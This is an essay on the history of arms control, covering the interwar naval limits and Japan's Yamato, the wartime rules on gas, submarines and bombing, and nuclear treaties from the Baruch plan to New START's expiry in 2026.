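By early 1937 Japan was the only major naval power still opposed to the 14-inch limit, according to the telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, published by the Office of the Historian. In March Japan refused to accept the limit, and it went back to 16 inches.

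On 4 November 1937, ten months after the Washington limits expired, workers at the Kure navy yard laid the keel of the *Yamato*. It would be the largest battleship ever built, with a standard displacement of more than 60,000 tons and 18.1-inch guns. Japan broke no treaty by building it, because Japan was no longer bound by any treaty that limited battleships.

Rumours reached the other navies within months. In February 1938 members of the British Parliament asked about Japanese ships of 43,000 tons (Hansard, 1938), and Time mentioned 46,000. Britain, France and the United States asked Japan for assurances, citing "persistent and cumulative reports" (ibiblio). Japan declined, replying that nobody could logically infer from its silence that its ships were oversized (Papers Past).

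France wanted firmer evidence before anyone abandoned the limits. In March an American dispatch from London, *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, reported that the French government could not establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships. The British thought it probably desirable to go ahead without delay. On 30 June the three powers raised the limit to 45,000 tons. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament, as Hansard records, that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the three could agree on. Britain promised to stay below 40,000 tons for the time being.

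So the clause worked much as its drafters intended, but the information behind it was poor. The *Yamato* was far larger than any rumour suggested. Her builders hid her behind camouflage netting, and the navy labelled her guns as 40-centimetre (15.7-inch) weapons. According to NavWeaps, most foreign attachés in Tokyo expected twelve 16-inch guns, and the Soviet attaché wrongly concluded that Japan could not machine anything larger without imported equipment. As late as October 1942, American naval intelligence put the ship at 35,000 tons with nine 16-inch guns. Weapons and Warfare's *Yamato 1941 Part I* (2020) gives the American estimate as 45,000 tons but agrees about the guns, and says the US Navy learned the truth only after the war.

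The Admiralty's confidence in 1932 was only partly justified. Foreign navies did find out that Japan was building battleships, as the Admiralty had predicted, but not how big the guns were, which it had thought impossible to hide. One reason is that Japan had closed itself off. Spies and newspapers had been enough in the 1920s partly because the Japanese navy was willing to talk. Pyke dates Japan's extreme secrecy from 1937, when its war with China began, and calls American assessments of the Japanese navy "consistently mediocre" throughout the interwar years.

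### Whether the treaties were worth having

The case for the treaties rests on the ships the powers did not build. From 1922 to the end of 1936, the treaties allowed the three largest navies to lay down only two new battleships, both British, except to replace ships lost by accident. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the limits restrained some arming for over a decade, and that the powers spent less on large warships even as they armed in other ways. According to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of his *Warships After Washington*, the naval historian John Jordan disagrees with many earlier writers and thinks the treaty was not disastrous for any of the five countries, since it set a stable ratio and avoided a race.

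Critics reply that the democracies gave up more than they gained. The United States had the industry to outbuild Japan but agreed not to use it, and also agreed not to develop the bases from which it might have defended the Philippines. Britain came out of the building holiday with an ageing fleet, since thirteen of its fifteen capital ships had been on the 1922 list. Under a January 1936 schedule described by the naval history site Navy General Board, Britain was to lay down ten battleships by 1940–41. It designed the first of them, the King George V class, around the 14-inch gun limit that Japan then refused to accept.

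Both arguments assume that governments would have paid for more ships if the treaties had not stopped them. That is doubtful for the United States, whose navy was still below the treaty limits in 1934, when Congress passed a law to build up to them. If Congress would not have paid for more ships anyway, the treaties saved less money than supporters say and weakened the navy less than critics say. The promise about bases is harder to excuse, though Congress might not have paid for a fortress on Guam either. The damage was also not decisive. Pyke finds that American planners correctly judged that Japan could not win a long war of attrition, and the limits on battleships did not change the industrial gap behind that judgement.

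Critics are right that the ratio fed Japanese resentment. The Fleet Faction organised around opposition to it, and Saito gave it as the reason for leaving. It is less clear that a higher ratio would have helped. The 1930 treaty gave Japan about 70 per cent in most of the newly capped classes, yet Japan gave notice of withdrawal within five years. By then it had also invaded Manchuria, violating a separate treaty on China that it had signed at the same Washington conference.

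In *Sunken Treaties*, Goldman (1994) distinguishes arms control that accompanies a settlement of the political conflict from arms control that only sets technical limits. The 1922 treaty was part of a wider bargain over China and the Pacific, and it held while Japan accepted that bargain. The 1936 treaty covered only gun sizes, tonnages and notification dates, and Japan, the first country it needed to restrain, had already left the negotiations.

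The 1930 treaty's few rules on how submarines could attack merchant ships survived all of this because the drafters had given them no expiry date.

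## Rules on gas, submarines and bombing in two world wars

The submarine rules of 1930 restricted how submarines could be used, and were part of an older effort to limit how armies and navies fight. In 1899, delegates from 26 states met at The Hague for a peace conference called by the Russian tsar. They adopted declarations against asphyxiating gas, expanding bullets and dropping explosives from balloons, but voted down a Russian proposal to ban submarines. Scharre and Lamberth judge that only the rule on bullets kept its weapon off the battlefield. By 1945 submarines had sunk thousands of merchant ships without warning and bombers had burned dozens of cities. Armies used gas heavily in the First World War, but the main powers did not use it against each other on the battlefield in the Second.

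### Gas

The International Peace Conference's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* banned only projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases, which left governments free to release gas by other means. The ban applied only in wars between parties to the declaration, and it lapsed if a country outside the declaration joined either side. Belgium ratified it on 4 September 1900, according to the Dutch government's list of parties, *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the use of projectiles*. Germany and France were also parties.

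On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tons of chlorine into the French lines. The defenders had no masks, and many fled, leaving a gap several miles wide. The German command had treated the attack as an experiment and had too few reserves to exploit the gap. Germany argued that it had broken no rule, because the 1899 Hague declaration covered gas projectiles and it had released the gas from cylinders. Scharre and Lamberth accept this as technically true of the declaration, though a separate Hague rule prohibited poison in general.

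Germany's motives were partly defensive. It knew that the French had experimented with gas grenades, and American newspapers had reported a French gas shell that did not exist. By the spring of 1915 every army was also desperate to break the stalemate in the trenches, and nobody yet knew that gas would do little to help.

Cylinders worked only when the wind was right, so both sides moved on to gas shells, which the declaration plainly banned. By the end of the war the armies had fired 66 million of them, containing 21 agents. Scharre and Lamberth put the deaths from gas at about 90,000, less than 1 per cent of the war's 17 million dead. Masks and other protective equipment kept deaths down, and gas had little effect on the war's outcome.

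Some officers wanted to keep gas, including General Amos Fries, the head of the US Chemical Warfare Service, who thought it was as sportsmanlike as the machine gun. But most opinion was against them, and in 1922 the five powers at the Washington conference signed a treaty banning gas in war. It never took effect because France did not ratify it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 repeated the ban and extended it to bacteriological weapons. Because many governments reserved the right to retaliate in kind, the protocol amounted to a promise not to use gas first. The United States and Japan signed it but did not ratify it before the Second World War.

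Italy was the first party to break the protocol on a large scale. It invaded Ethiopia, another party, in October 1935. From December, its aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, on soldiers and villagers who had almost no protection. The League of Nations had imposed sanctions on Italy for the invasion, but these did not include oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won. Japan used gas in China from the late 1930s. Scharre and Lamberth describe the amounts as small, although Chinese historians count about 2,000 separate uses. Neither Ethiopia nor China had chemical weapons to retaliate with.

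In the European war, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, and Germany had secretly developed nerve agents, which were far deadlier. Scharre and Lamberth mention a few isolated uses of gas by German and Polish troops in Poland, which may have been accidental or unauthorised. Britain planned to use gas if Germany invaded, chiefly against captured ports, where dockworkers would have no protection. It expected explosive bombs to work better against troops on the beaches. The United States considered using gas in an invasion of Japan.

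Germany's use of gas to murder people it held captive during the Second World War was the deadliest in history. In 1940 it began killing disabled patients with carbon monoxide. In the Holocaust it murdered about six million Jews, shooting and starving many of them and killing others in gas vans and gas chambers with carbon monoxide or Zyklon B, a pesticide that releases cyanide. It also gassed Roma, Soviet prisoners of war and others. The Geneva Protocol's drafters had in mind armies using gas against an enemy, and the restraint that followed applied only to that use.

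### Submarines

Under the law of 1914, a warship could attack an enemy warship without warning, but it had to warn a merchant ship, let it surrender and search it for contraband, meaning goods that would help the enemy fight. It could then seize the ship as a "prize" or, in some circumstances, sink it, but only after making sure the crew would be safe.

A submarine that obeyed these rules lost the advantage of surprise. It had to surface, where even a merchant ship could ram it or sink it with a small gun. It had no room for the other ship's crew and no sailors to spare to take a captured ship to port.

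British policy made it more dangerous for submarines to follow the rules. Britain began arming merchant ships in 1913. The next year Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that the guns were only for defence against other armed merchant ships. But the captains' instructions allowed them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In the first months of the war, German submarines mostly attacked warships, and fired a warning shot before stopping merchant vessels. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area, in effect blockading Germany. In February 1915 Germany retaliated by declaring a war zone around the British Isles, where it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed that both sides return to the old rules. Germany agreed, but Britain refused, arguing among other things that submarines could not follow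 the rules effectively.

On 7 May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them Americans. American protests led Germany to restrict its attacks for parts of the next year and a half. In January 1917 Germany dropped the restrictions, hoping to win quickly, and in April the United States entered the war. German submarines sank more than 5,000 ships in all, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Silent Service* (2025). Navies therefore knew how effective submarines could be when the next round of negotiations began.

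At Washington in 1921–22, Britain, which depended on imported supplies, proposed abolishing submarines. The other powers refused but condemned Germany's use of them. *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, by Mallison and Mallison, recounts that an advisory committee of the American delegation reported that the public's sense of fair play would bring down any administration that tried unlimited submarine warfare. Elihu Root, an American delegate, drafted an article under which anyone who broke the existing rules on attacking merchant ships could be tried as if for piracy, even if a superior had ordered the attack. When an Italian delegate asked for a definition of a merchant ship, Root replied that no term in international law was better understood. The treaty left the term undefined, and it never took effect because France refused to ratify it.

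The 1930 London treaty revived the rule without the piracy clause. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting its passengers, crew and papers "in a place of safety", unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. The ship's lifeboats counted as safe only in good enough weather and near land or another vessel. In 1932 an article from the U.S. Naval Institute pointed out that an ordinary submarine, unaided on the open sea, could not provide a place of safety. According to the Naval Submarine League, Hyman Rickover, an American submariner who later led the navy's nuclear programme, argued before the Second World War that navies would have to abandon the treaty rules.

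In 1936 the powers restated the rule in a separate protocol and invited other states to accept it. Many, including Germany, did so within about a year. The UK Government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* also lists the landlocked states of Afghanistan, Austria and Czechoslovakia. These states gave up nothing by accepting, so the number of acceptances is weak evidence of how well the rule would hold in war.

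Germany included the rules in the code it issued to its submarine commanders, and on 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered the navy to obey them. That evening a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia*, apparently because its commander mistook her for an armed merchant cruiser. Britain armed its merchant ships again. A 1938 British handbook allowed captains to fire first if the enemy adopted a policy of sinking ships without warning, and Britain later told them that Germany had done so. Merchant ships could also now radio a submarine's position to the navy. Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that used their radios when stopped or sailed without lights near Britain. Its compliance with the rules lasted about six weeks, and by 17 October it had extended the permission to all enemy merchant ships, though passenger ships remained protected for a time.

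The United States abandoned the rule within hours of entering the war. In March 1941 Admiral Edward Kalbfus recommended unrestricted submarine and air warfare against Japan, but the navy's senior advisory body, the General Board, rejected this. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, kept the memorandum. *Execute Against Japan* (Wisecup 2010), a review of Joel Holwitt's history of the decision, explains that Stark knew the State Department would never consent, so he did not raise the question before the war. He wrote instead to Admiral Thomas Hart, commander of the Asiatic Fleet, who understood what to expect.

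Hart gave his order about two hours after the first Japanese strike on Pearl Harbor. According to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, Stark followed at 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, ordering the navy to "execute against Japan unrestricted air and submarine warfare". Wisecup reports that no known document shows US civilian leaders taking part in the decision, although German submarine warfare had been a major reason the United States entered the First World War.

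After the war, the victors tried Admiral Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines and then its navy, at the International Military Tribunal in Nuremberg. The judges would not convict him for attacking armed British merchant ships, but they found that he had broken the 1936 rules by sinking neutral ships without warning in zones that Germany had declared dangerous. They also found that his orders against rescuing crews violated the rules, as Harbin explains in *Sinking the "Fellowship of the Sea"*.

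One of those orders followed an attempted rescue. In September 1942 a German submarine sank the troopship *Laconia*, and its captain discovered that she had been carrying 1,800 Italian prisoners. He sent an unencrypted radio call for help, promising not to attack ships that came, and Dönitz sent other submarines to assist. An American aircraft then bombed the first submarine while it was towing lifeboats. The next day Dönitz forbade his captains to rescue survivors. The tribunal strongly censured the order's ambiguous wording but did not find that he had used it to order the killing of survivors.

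Dönitz's lawyer, Otto Kranzbühler, sent written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet. Nimitz answered under oath that American submarines generally did not rescue enemy survivors if doing so would add undue risk or prevent them from completing their mission. The judges sentenced Dönitz to ten years on other grounds and added nothing for his breaches of the submarine rules. Mallison and Mallison think the finding about neutral ships was wrong as well, because by then British controls had drawn almost all neutral shipping in the Atlantic war zone into the Allied war effort. The 1936 protocol almost immediately failed to limit conduct in a major war, but it is still in force ninety years later, and the Lieber Institute notes that states have made no new treaty specifically on submarine warfare since.

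### Bombing

The 1899 ban on dropping explosives from balloons expired after five years, as its drafters had intended. A second Hague conference renewed it in 1907, but Germany, France, Russia and Japan did not join the renewed ban. A general rule against bombarding undefended towns also applied to aircraft, but it did not define what counted as a defence.

In August 1914 a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège, missed its target and killed nine civilians. Germany later carried out 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain. The raids killed about 1,400 people and did little military damage, but they badly frightened Londoners. Between the wars Giulio Douhet, an Italian theorist of air power, argued that air attacks on cities would make civilians rise up and demand peace. Hugh Trenchard, head of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), claimed, apparently without evidence, that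 the effect of bombing on morale was twenty times its material effect. The RAF built long-range bombers to test the idea.

In 1923 a commission of jurists drew up rules of air warfare at The Hague. The rules banned bombing to terrorise civilians and allowed attacks only on military targets. A crew could not attack even a military target if that meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, however, it could bomb towns if the concentration of troops there was important enough to justify the danger to civilians. Governments never adopted these rules, which would have been hard to apply because factories, ports and railway stations stood in the middle of cities and bombers could not aim accurately. In 1938 the League of Nations also declared deliberate attacks on civilians illegal in a resolution.

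When war broke out in September 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the governments involved to promise not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities as long as their opponents also refrained. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany still bombed Warsaw heavily that month, arguing that its defences made the city a legal target. Scharre and Lamberth think Poland's weakness mattered more. Poland managed only one air attack on Germany, against a factory.

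Germany and Britain were more careful with each other. Hitler initially forbade air attacks on the British navy unless Britain attacked first. Britain bombed German ships but not targets on land, where civilians were at greater risk. In May 1940, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing about 1,000 people, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000. Britain then began bombing oil plants, railways and factories in Germany. These were nominally military targets, but the RAF's aim was so poor that in practice it bombed the surrounding cities. Germany replied with small raids. Hermann Göring, its air force chief, told crews to avoid unnecessary civilian deaths, and only Hitler could order "terror attacks" in reprisal.

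On the night of 24 August 1940, several German crews lost their way and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and a furious Hitler promised to eradicate British cities. In September Germany began the Blitz, its long bombing campaign against London and other cities. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that both governments escalated through accident, miscalculation and anger, not because either had decided that escalation was in its interest.

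Britain would probably have turned to bombing cities even without the navigational error of August 1940, though the timing supports the view that the error set it off. By then the RAF had been bombing industrial cities for three months, and after the fall of France it had few other ways to attack Germany. In 1941 a British study of photographs found that only about one in three of the crews who reported attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The government could give up on most of these attacks or choose targets large enough to hit. In February 1942 it ordered the RAF to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. This policy, known as area bombing, made the city itself the target.

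The RAF estimated that the Allies had destroyed at least 40 per cent of each of more than twenty German cities. In March 1945 American bombers burned much of Tokyo in a single night, and in August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The raids on Britain and Germany did not produce the uprisings that Douhet had predicted.

### Why restraint lasted for gas

Fear of retaliation helps explain why Germany and the Allies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. In 1943 Roosevelt announced that the United States would not use it first but would answer any use in kind. Germany could expect the same from Britain, and German experts wrongly believed that the Allies probably also had nerve agents. The powers that did use gas, in Ethiopia, China and the death camps, used it on people who could not respond with gas of their own.

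But fear of retaliation alone does not explain the restraint on gas. Britain and Germany both feared being bombed and both had bombers to retaliate with, yet they bombed each other's cities. By 1945 Japan could do almost nothing to American cities, yet the United States did not use gas against it. In July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to consider drenching German cities with gas. They advised against it, partly because Germany might retaliate and partly because they did not expect gas to be decisive.

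Retaliation was a weak threat against submarines because the British surface fleet had already driven most German merchant ships off the oceans, leaving Britain few to sink in reply. Germany's main risk was that its attacks would bring the United States into the war, as they had in 1917.

The military value of the weapons also helps explain the difference. By 1939 armies expected little from gas, but submarines could threaten to starve Britain, and in the Pacific American submarines sank more than half of Japan's merchant tonnage. Bombing fits this explanation less well, because attacks on civilian morale did not work. But air forces had expected them to work, and a government can only decide whether to keep a rule based on the value it expects a weapon to have.

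Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on the clarity of the rule. They draw on the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that unspoken limits between enemies last when they rest on a simple line that both sides can see, which he called a focal point. "No gas" is such a line, whereas a rule allowing some gas would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. The rules on bombing raised similar questions, since they allowed an attack on a factory but not on the houses next to it.

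An incident in the Second World War suggests how much a clear line can help. In December 1943, German bombers attacking the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship that was secretly carrying mustard gas bombs, which the Allies had brought to Italy in case Germany used gas first. The gas killed at least 80 servicemen and an unknown number of civilians, but neither side went on to use gas in battle. The Allies could see that the release was an accident, whereas after a stray raid on London nobody could easily tell a mistake from a change of policy. Governments also had more control over gas than over submarines or bombing, because they could keep it in depots until a senior commander approved its use. A submarine captain or bomber crew had to decide alone what to attack.

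Clarity explains the submarine case less well. The 1936 rule was precise, even about when a lifeboat counted as safe. A captain who could not rescue the crew was not allowed to sink the ship. But obeying the rule would have stopped submarines from doing what made them valuable. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a rule limiting submarines to attacks on warships would have been possible. Captains would have found it easier to follow, but Germany would have had to give up its best means of cutting off British supplies.

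In *Which norms matter?*, the political scientist Legro (1997) used gas, submarines and bombing to test whether stronger rules produce more restraint. He rated each rule's strength by how specific it was, how long it had lasted and withstood challenges, and how widely governments accepted it. He then compared these ratings with what states did in the Second World War. By his criteria, the submarine rules were at least as strong as the ban on gas, and the bombing rules were the weakest. If strength had determined restraint, the submarine rules would have held about as well as the gas ban.

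Legro found that organisational culture, the beliefs within a military service about the right way to fight, predicted the outcomes better. The RAF had organised itself around the strategic bomber, while the German air force put more emphasis on supporting armies, and Britain began bombing German cities before Germany began bombing British ones. Germany's submarine service saw attacks on trade as its main purpose, while the British navy gave priority to battleships and was slower to abandon the submarine rules. Most armies disliked gas because it slowed their movements and complicated their supplies, so they seldom pressed to use it.

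Legro's critics dispute how much culture adds. Michael Desch, a political scientist who stresses power and material interests, argues that culture at best supplements those explanations. With gas, a cautious military culture and a fear of retaliation would both lead to restraint, so we cannot tell from the outcome which was responsible. Geography may also have shaped the military cultures. Germany had land borders to fight across and built an air force to help its army, while Britain, an island, wanted a way to strike from a distance.

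Richard Price, who has written a history of the taboo on chemical weapons, objects that the stigma against gas helped make armies reluctant to prepare for it. If he is right, Legro's comparison attributes part of the rule's effect to military culture and so understates the rule's strength.

The American navy's conduct is hard to reconcile with Legro's explanation. Wisecup reports that before the war the navy trained submarine crews to fight fast enemy warships and developed very few of the tactics they would later use against merchant ships. Many officers believed that under the 1930 rule they could be treated as pirates if they torpedoed a merchant ship without warning. Both the navy's habits and the rule, which had influenced its training for a decade, therefore favoured restraint. But Japan's dependence on shipping was a reason to sink merchant ships, and Stark had settled on unrestricted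 warfare before the first attack, so the rule did not delay the order.

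## Nuclear and biological treaties, 1945–2026

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed the first plan to control nuclear weapons. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from uranium mines to reactors, and could send inspectors into any country. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it would have had to admit the inspectors and give up its veto over punishments while the United States still had the only atomic bombs. It demanded that the United States destroy its bombs first, but the United States refused because it did not trust a ban without inspections.

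The Soviet Union tested a nuclear bomb in 1949, and it and the United States continued to disagree about inspectors for decades. Coe and Vaynman cite a 1951 CIA study that had identified the transparency–security trade-off. American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections that their own government would have considered unsafe, because they were confident the Soviet Union would refuse and appear to be blocking an agreement.

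The early agreements covered places where inspections were harmless or unnecessary. In 1959 the Soviet Union accepted inspections in Antarctica, where it had no military secrets to protect. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake.

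### Counting silos from space

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing each side's long- and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing numbers, with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused because it disliked inspections and because a freeze would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States. American officials also had private doubts, since inspectors checking missiles might learn how American warheads were designed to get past defences.

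Eight years later, in May 1972, the two countries signed a similar agreement without any inspectors. This interim agreement, produced by the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), froze the number of launchers, meaning silos and submarine missile tubes, for five years. By then each country could photograph the other's territory by satellite, and missile silos take a long time to dig and cannot be moved. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them.

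Coe and Vaynman point out that satellites determined what the agreement limited as well as how the parties checked it. The 1964 proposal was about missiles, but satellites could reliably count only their launchers, so the negotiators limited launchers instead. Satellites also could not count the warheads inside a missile, and the agreement did not limit those. The United States was already fitting several separately aimed warheads to each missile, and the Soviet Union soon did the same. Warheads therefore increased by thousands while the number of launchers barely changed, much as the naval powers had built cruisers when they could no longer build battleships.

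On the same day, the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. Each side feared that it would have to build many more missiles if the other could shoot most of them down. The treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. Missile defence at the time needed enormous radars, which satellites could see. In 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty did not permit it. The Soviet Union claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space, but admitted in 1989 that it was a violation and agreed to dismantle it. The treaty survived because the United States had found the radar before it was working and thought the limits were still worth keeping.

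### Inspecting a missile factory

Satellites were much less useful for monitoring the missiles that worried Europe in the 1980s. The Soviet SS-20 could reach targets across the continent, and the American Pershing II, based in West Germany, would have given Soviet leaders only minutes of warning. Both used mobile launchers, which crews could move at night and hide. To verify a ban, each side needed a way to see inside the other's factories and bases.

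The United States first proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections of any site that might be connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused because it believed the inspectors would really be looking for weaknesses in its other weapons. As an agreement became more likely, the Americans realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, where they might learn about stealth aircraft, radar and industrial processes. Officials nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections at all, and Coe and Vaynman recount that the United States decided it could not accept the inspections it had proposed.

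The hardest case was a Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which had made the SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two looked alike from outside, and their first stages were identical. An inspector who opened every canister leaving the plant could have told them apart, but would also have learned a great deal about the SS-25. American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the factory exit that measured the second stage, where the dimensions differed, through the closed canister. Inspectors could then confirm that a missile was not an SS-20 without seeing its other components. The American inspectors lived near the plant and watched its gate but did not go inside. Soviet inspectors did the same at a former Pershing plant in Utah.

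Both sides understood that this system would miss some kinds of violation, such as an old missile hidden in a forest, which would never pass the factory gate. But a force of such missiles would be hard to maintain and train with in secret, and the negotiators accepted the remaining risk. The Soviet side watched the scanner closely and later complained that it was recording images a few centimetres larger than the rules allowed.

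The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, gave inspectors access to declared bases and let them watch the missiles being destroyed. By 1991 the two countries had eliminated 2,692 missiles.

The scanner would probably not have been enough without a change of leadership in Moscow. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, General Sergei Akhromeyev, head of the General Staff, objected that inspections of conventional forces in Europe would expose the disorganisation of Soviet divisions, and foreigners would "see all that shame". The politicians overruled him. Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, had concluded that the generals were mostly hiding incompetence, and that exposing it would do little to change the balance of power. Soviet negotiators even offered to let inspectors inside the factories,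 which was more than the Americans by then wanted. Coe and Vaynman take this as evidence that both governments had come to see the transparency–security trade-off as mild. The Soviet army had the same secrets in 1986 as in 1983, so this is also evidence that the size of the trade-off depends partly on who is judging it.

### How the limits ended

Arms control treaties can end in three ways. A government can cheat while claiming to comply, it can give notice and withdraw under the treaty's exit clause, as Japan did in 1934, or the parties can let the treaty expire without replacing it. Better verification might have prevented cheating, but it could have done little about a government that openly decided to leave or declined to renew.

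President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, arguing that the United States needed defences against missiles from states such as North Korea and Iran. No Russian violation prompted the decision. President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but did not treat it as a crisis. The day after it took effect in June 2002, however, Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as Russia's answer to American missile defence. Russia might have wanted some of these weapons anyway, but the negotiators of 1972 had feared roughly this sequence of events.

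An accusation of cheating led to withdrawal from the INF Treaty. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile that could fly more than 500 kilometres, the treaty's lower limit. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. According to American intelligence, Russia first tested it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and then over short distances from a mobile launcher. Neither set of tests alone would have looked like a violation. Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty with missile-defence launchers in Romania that could also fire cruise missiles.

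Inspectors could not settle the argument because the treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister to foreign officers, but the United States replied that nobody could judge the missile's range by looking at it. The United States gave notice of withdrawal the following month, with the support of its NATO allies, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. It also had reason to leave because China had never joined the treaty and had built many missiles of the kind the treaty banned. The United States had detected enough to be sure of Russia's violation, but six years of complaints and threats had not persuaded Russia to give up the missile.

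New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had been in force since 2011, and the parties used their only permitted extension in 2021. The Signal's *Trump calls for new nuclear arms treaty as New START expires* (2026) gives its caps as 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. Unlike SALT I, it limited warheads, and inspectors could visit bases to count them on individual missiles.

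New START's verification ended well before its caps did. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022, and in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, it suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to stay within its limits. *Responding to Putin's Proposal to Extend New START*, from Stanford's CISAC, explains that the warhead limit is hard to monitor without inspections and notifications. In January 2025 the US government could say only that Russia may have exceeded the limit of 1,550 warheads during the previous year. That is a much weaker charge than President Donald Trump's statement, quoted by DW (2026), that the treaty "is being grossly violated". Russia had certainly broken the rules on inspection, but the evidence that it had broken the caps was thin, partly because it had refused to resume inspections.

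In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's caps for another year if the United States did the same. Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). On the day the treaty expired, Trump asked for a new and better one instead.

### Limits and talks in late 2026

No treaty now limits the number of American or Russian nuclear weapons. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament in February 2026 that Russia would keep to the limits in the expired New START treaty "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. The United States and the Soviet Union also kept observing the SALT I freeze after it expired in 1977, but they were still negotiating then. In 2026 there were no negotiations, and neither side could inspect the other's missiles. Rose Gottemoeller,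 who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators that if the United States began adding warheads to its missiles, Russia could add them faster.

Talks on a replacement had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in the first summit of its kind. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Their joint statement contained no limits or steps towards them.

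China's smaller arsenal makes a three-way treaty hard to design. China has more than 600 warheads, while Russia and the United States are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). A freeze at present numbers would hold China to about 12 per cent of either country's total, and Japan resented a naval ratio of 60 per cent in 1922. Equal caps at the old New START level would let China more than double its forces. China has traditionally said that the other two must make deep cuts first. Xi left that condition out of his statement before the summit, which may signal flexibility or mean very little.

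### Keeping the bomb from spreading

Efforts to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons have done better than efforts to limit the largest arsenals. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility that 15, 20 or 25 countries would have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had tested them when he spoke. Today nine have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

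The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognised the first five countries to test nuclear weapons as nuclear powers. They promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and every other member promised not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that members do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It concentrates on the material because that is the easiest part of a weapons programme to watch. Enriching uranium or producing plutonium takes large plants and a lot of time. By contrast, Coe and Vaynman note that a state could turn the material into a bomb quickly, at many military sites, and disguise the work as tests of ordinary explosives.

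Kennedy's figure is a poor measure of what the treaty achieved. He was arguing for a test ban, which gave him reason to describe a frightening future. Many countries also had other motives for staying non-nuclear. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and the United States threatened to withdraw its support from South Korea when it found a secret programme there in the 1970s. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so it did not bind them. But almost every country joined, including many that could have built a bomb. South Africa dismantled six bombs before signing in 1991, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. The treaty gave such governments a way to show their neighbours that they had stopped. Without it, each would have had more reason to keep the option of building a bomb in case the others kept theirs.

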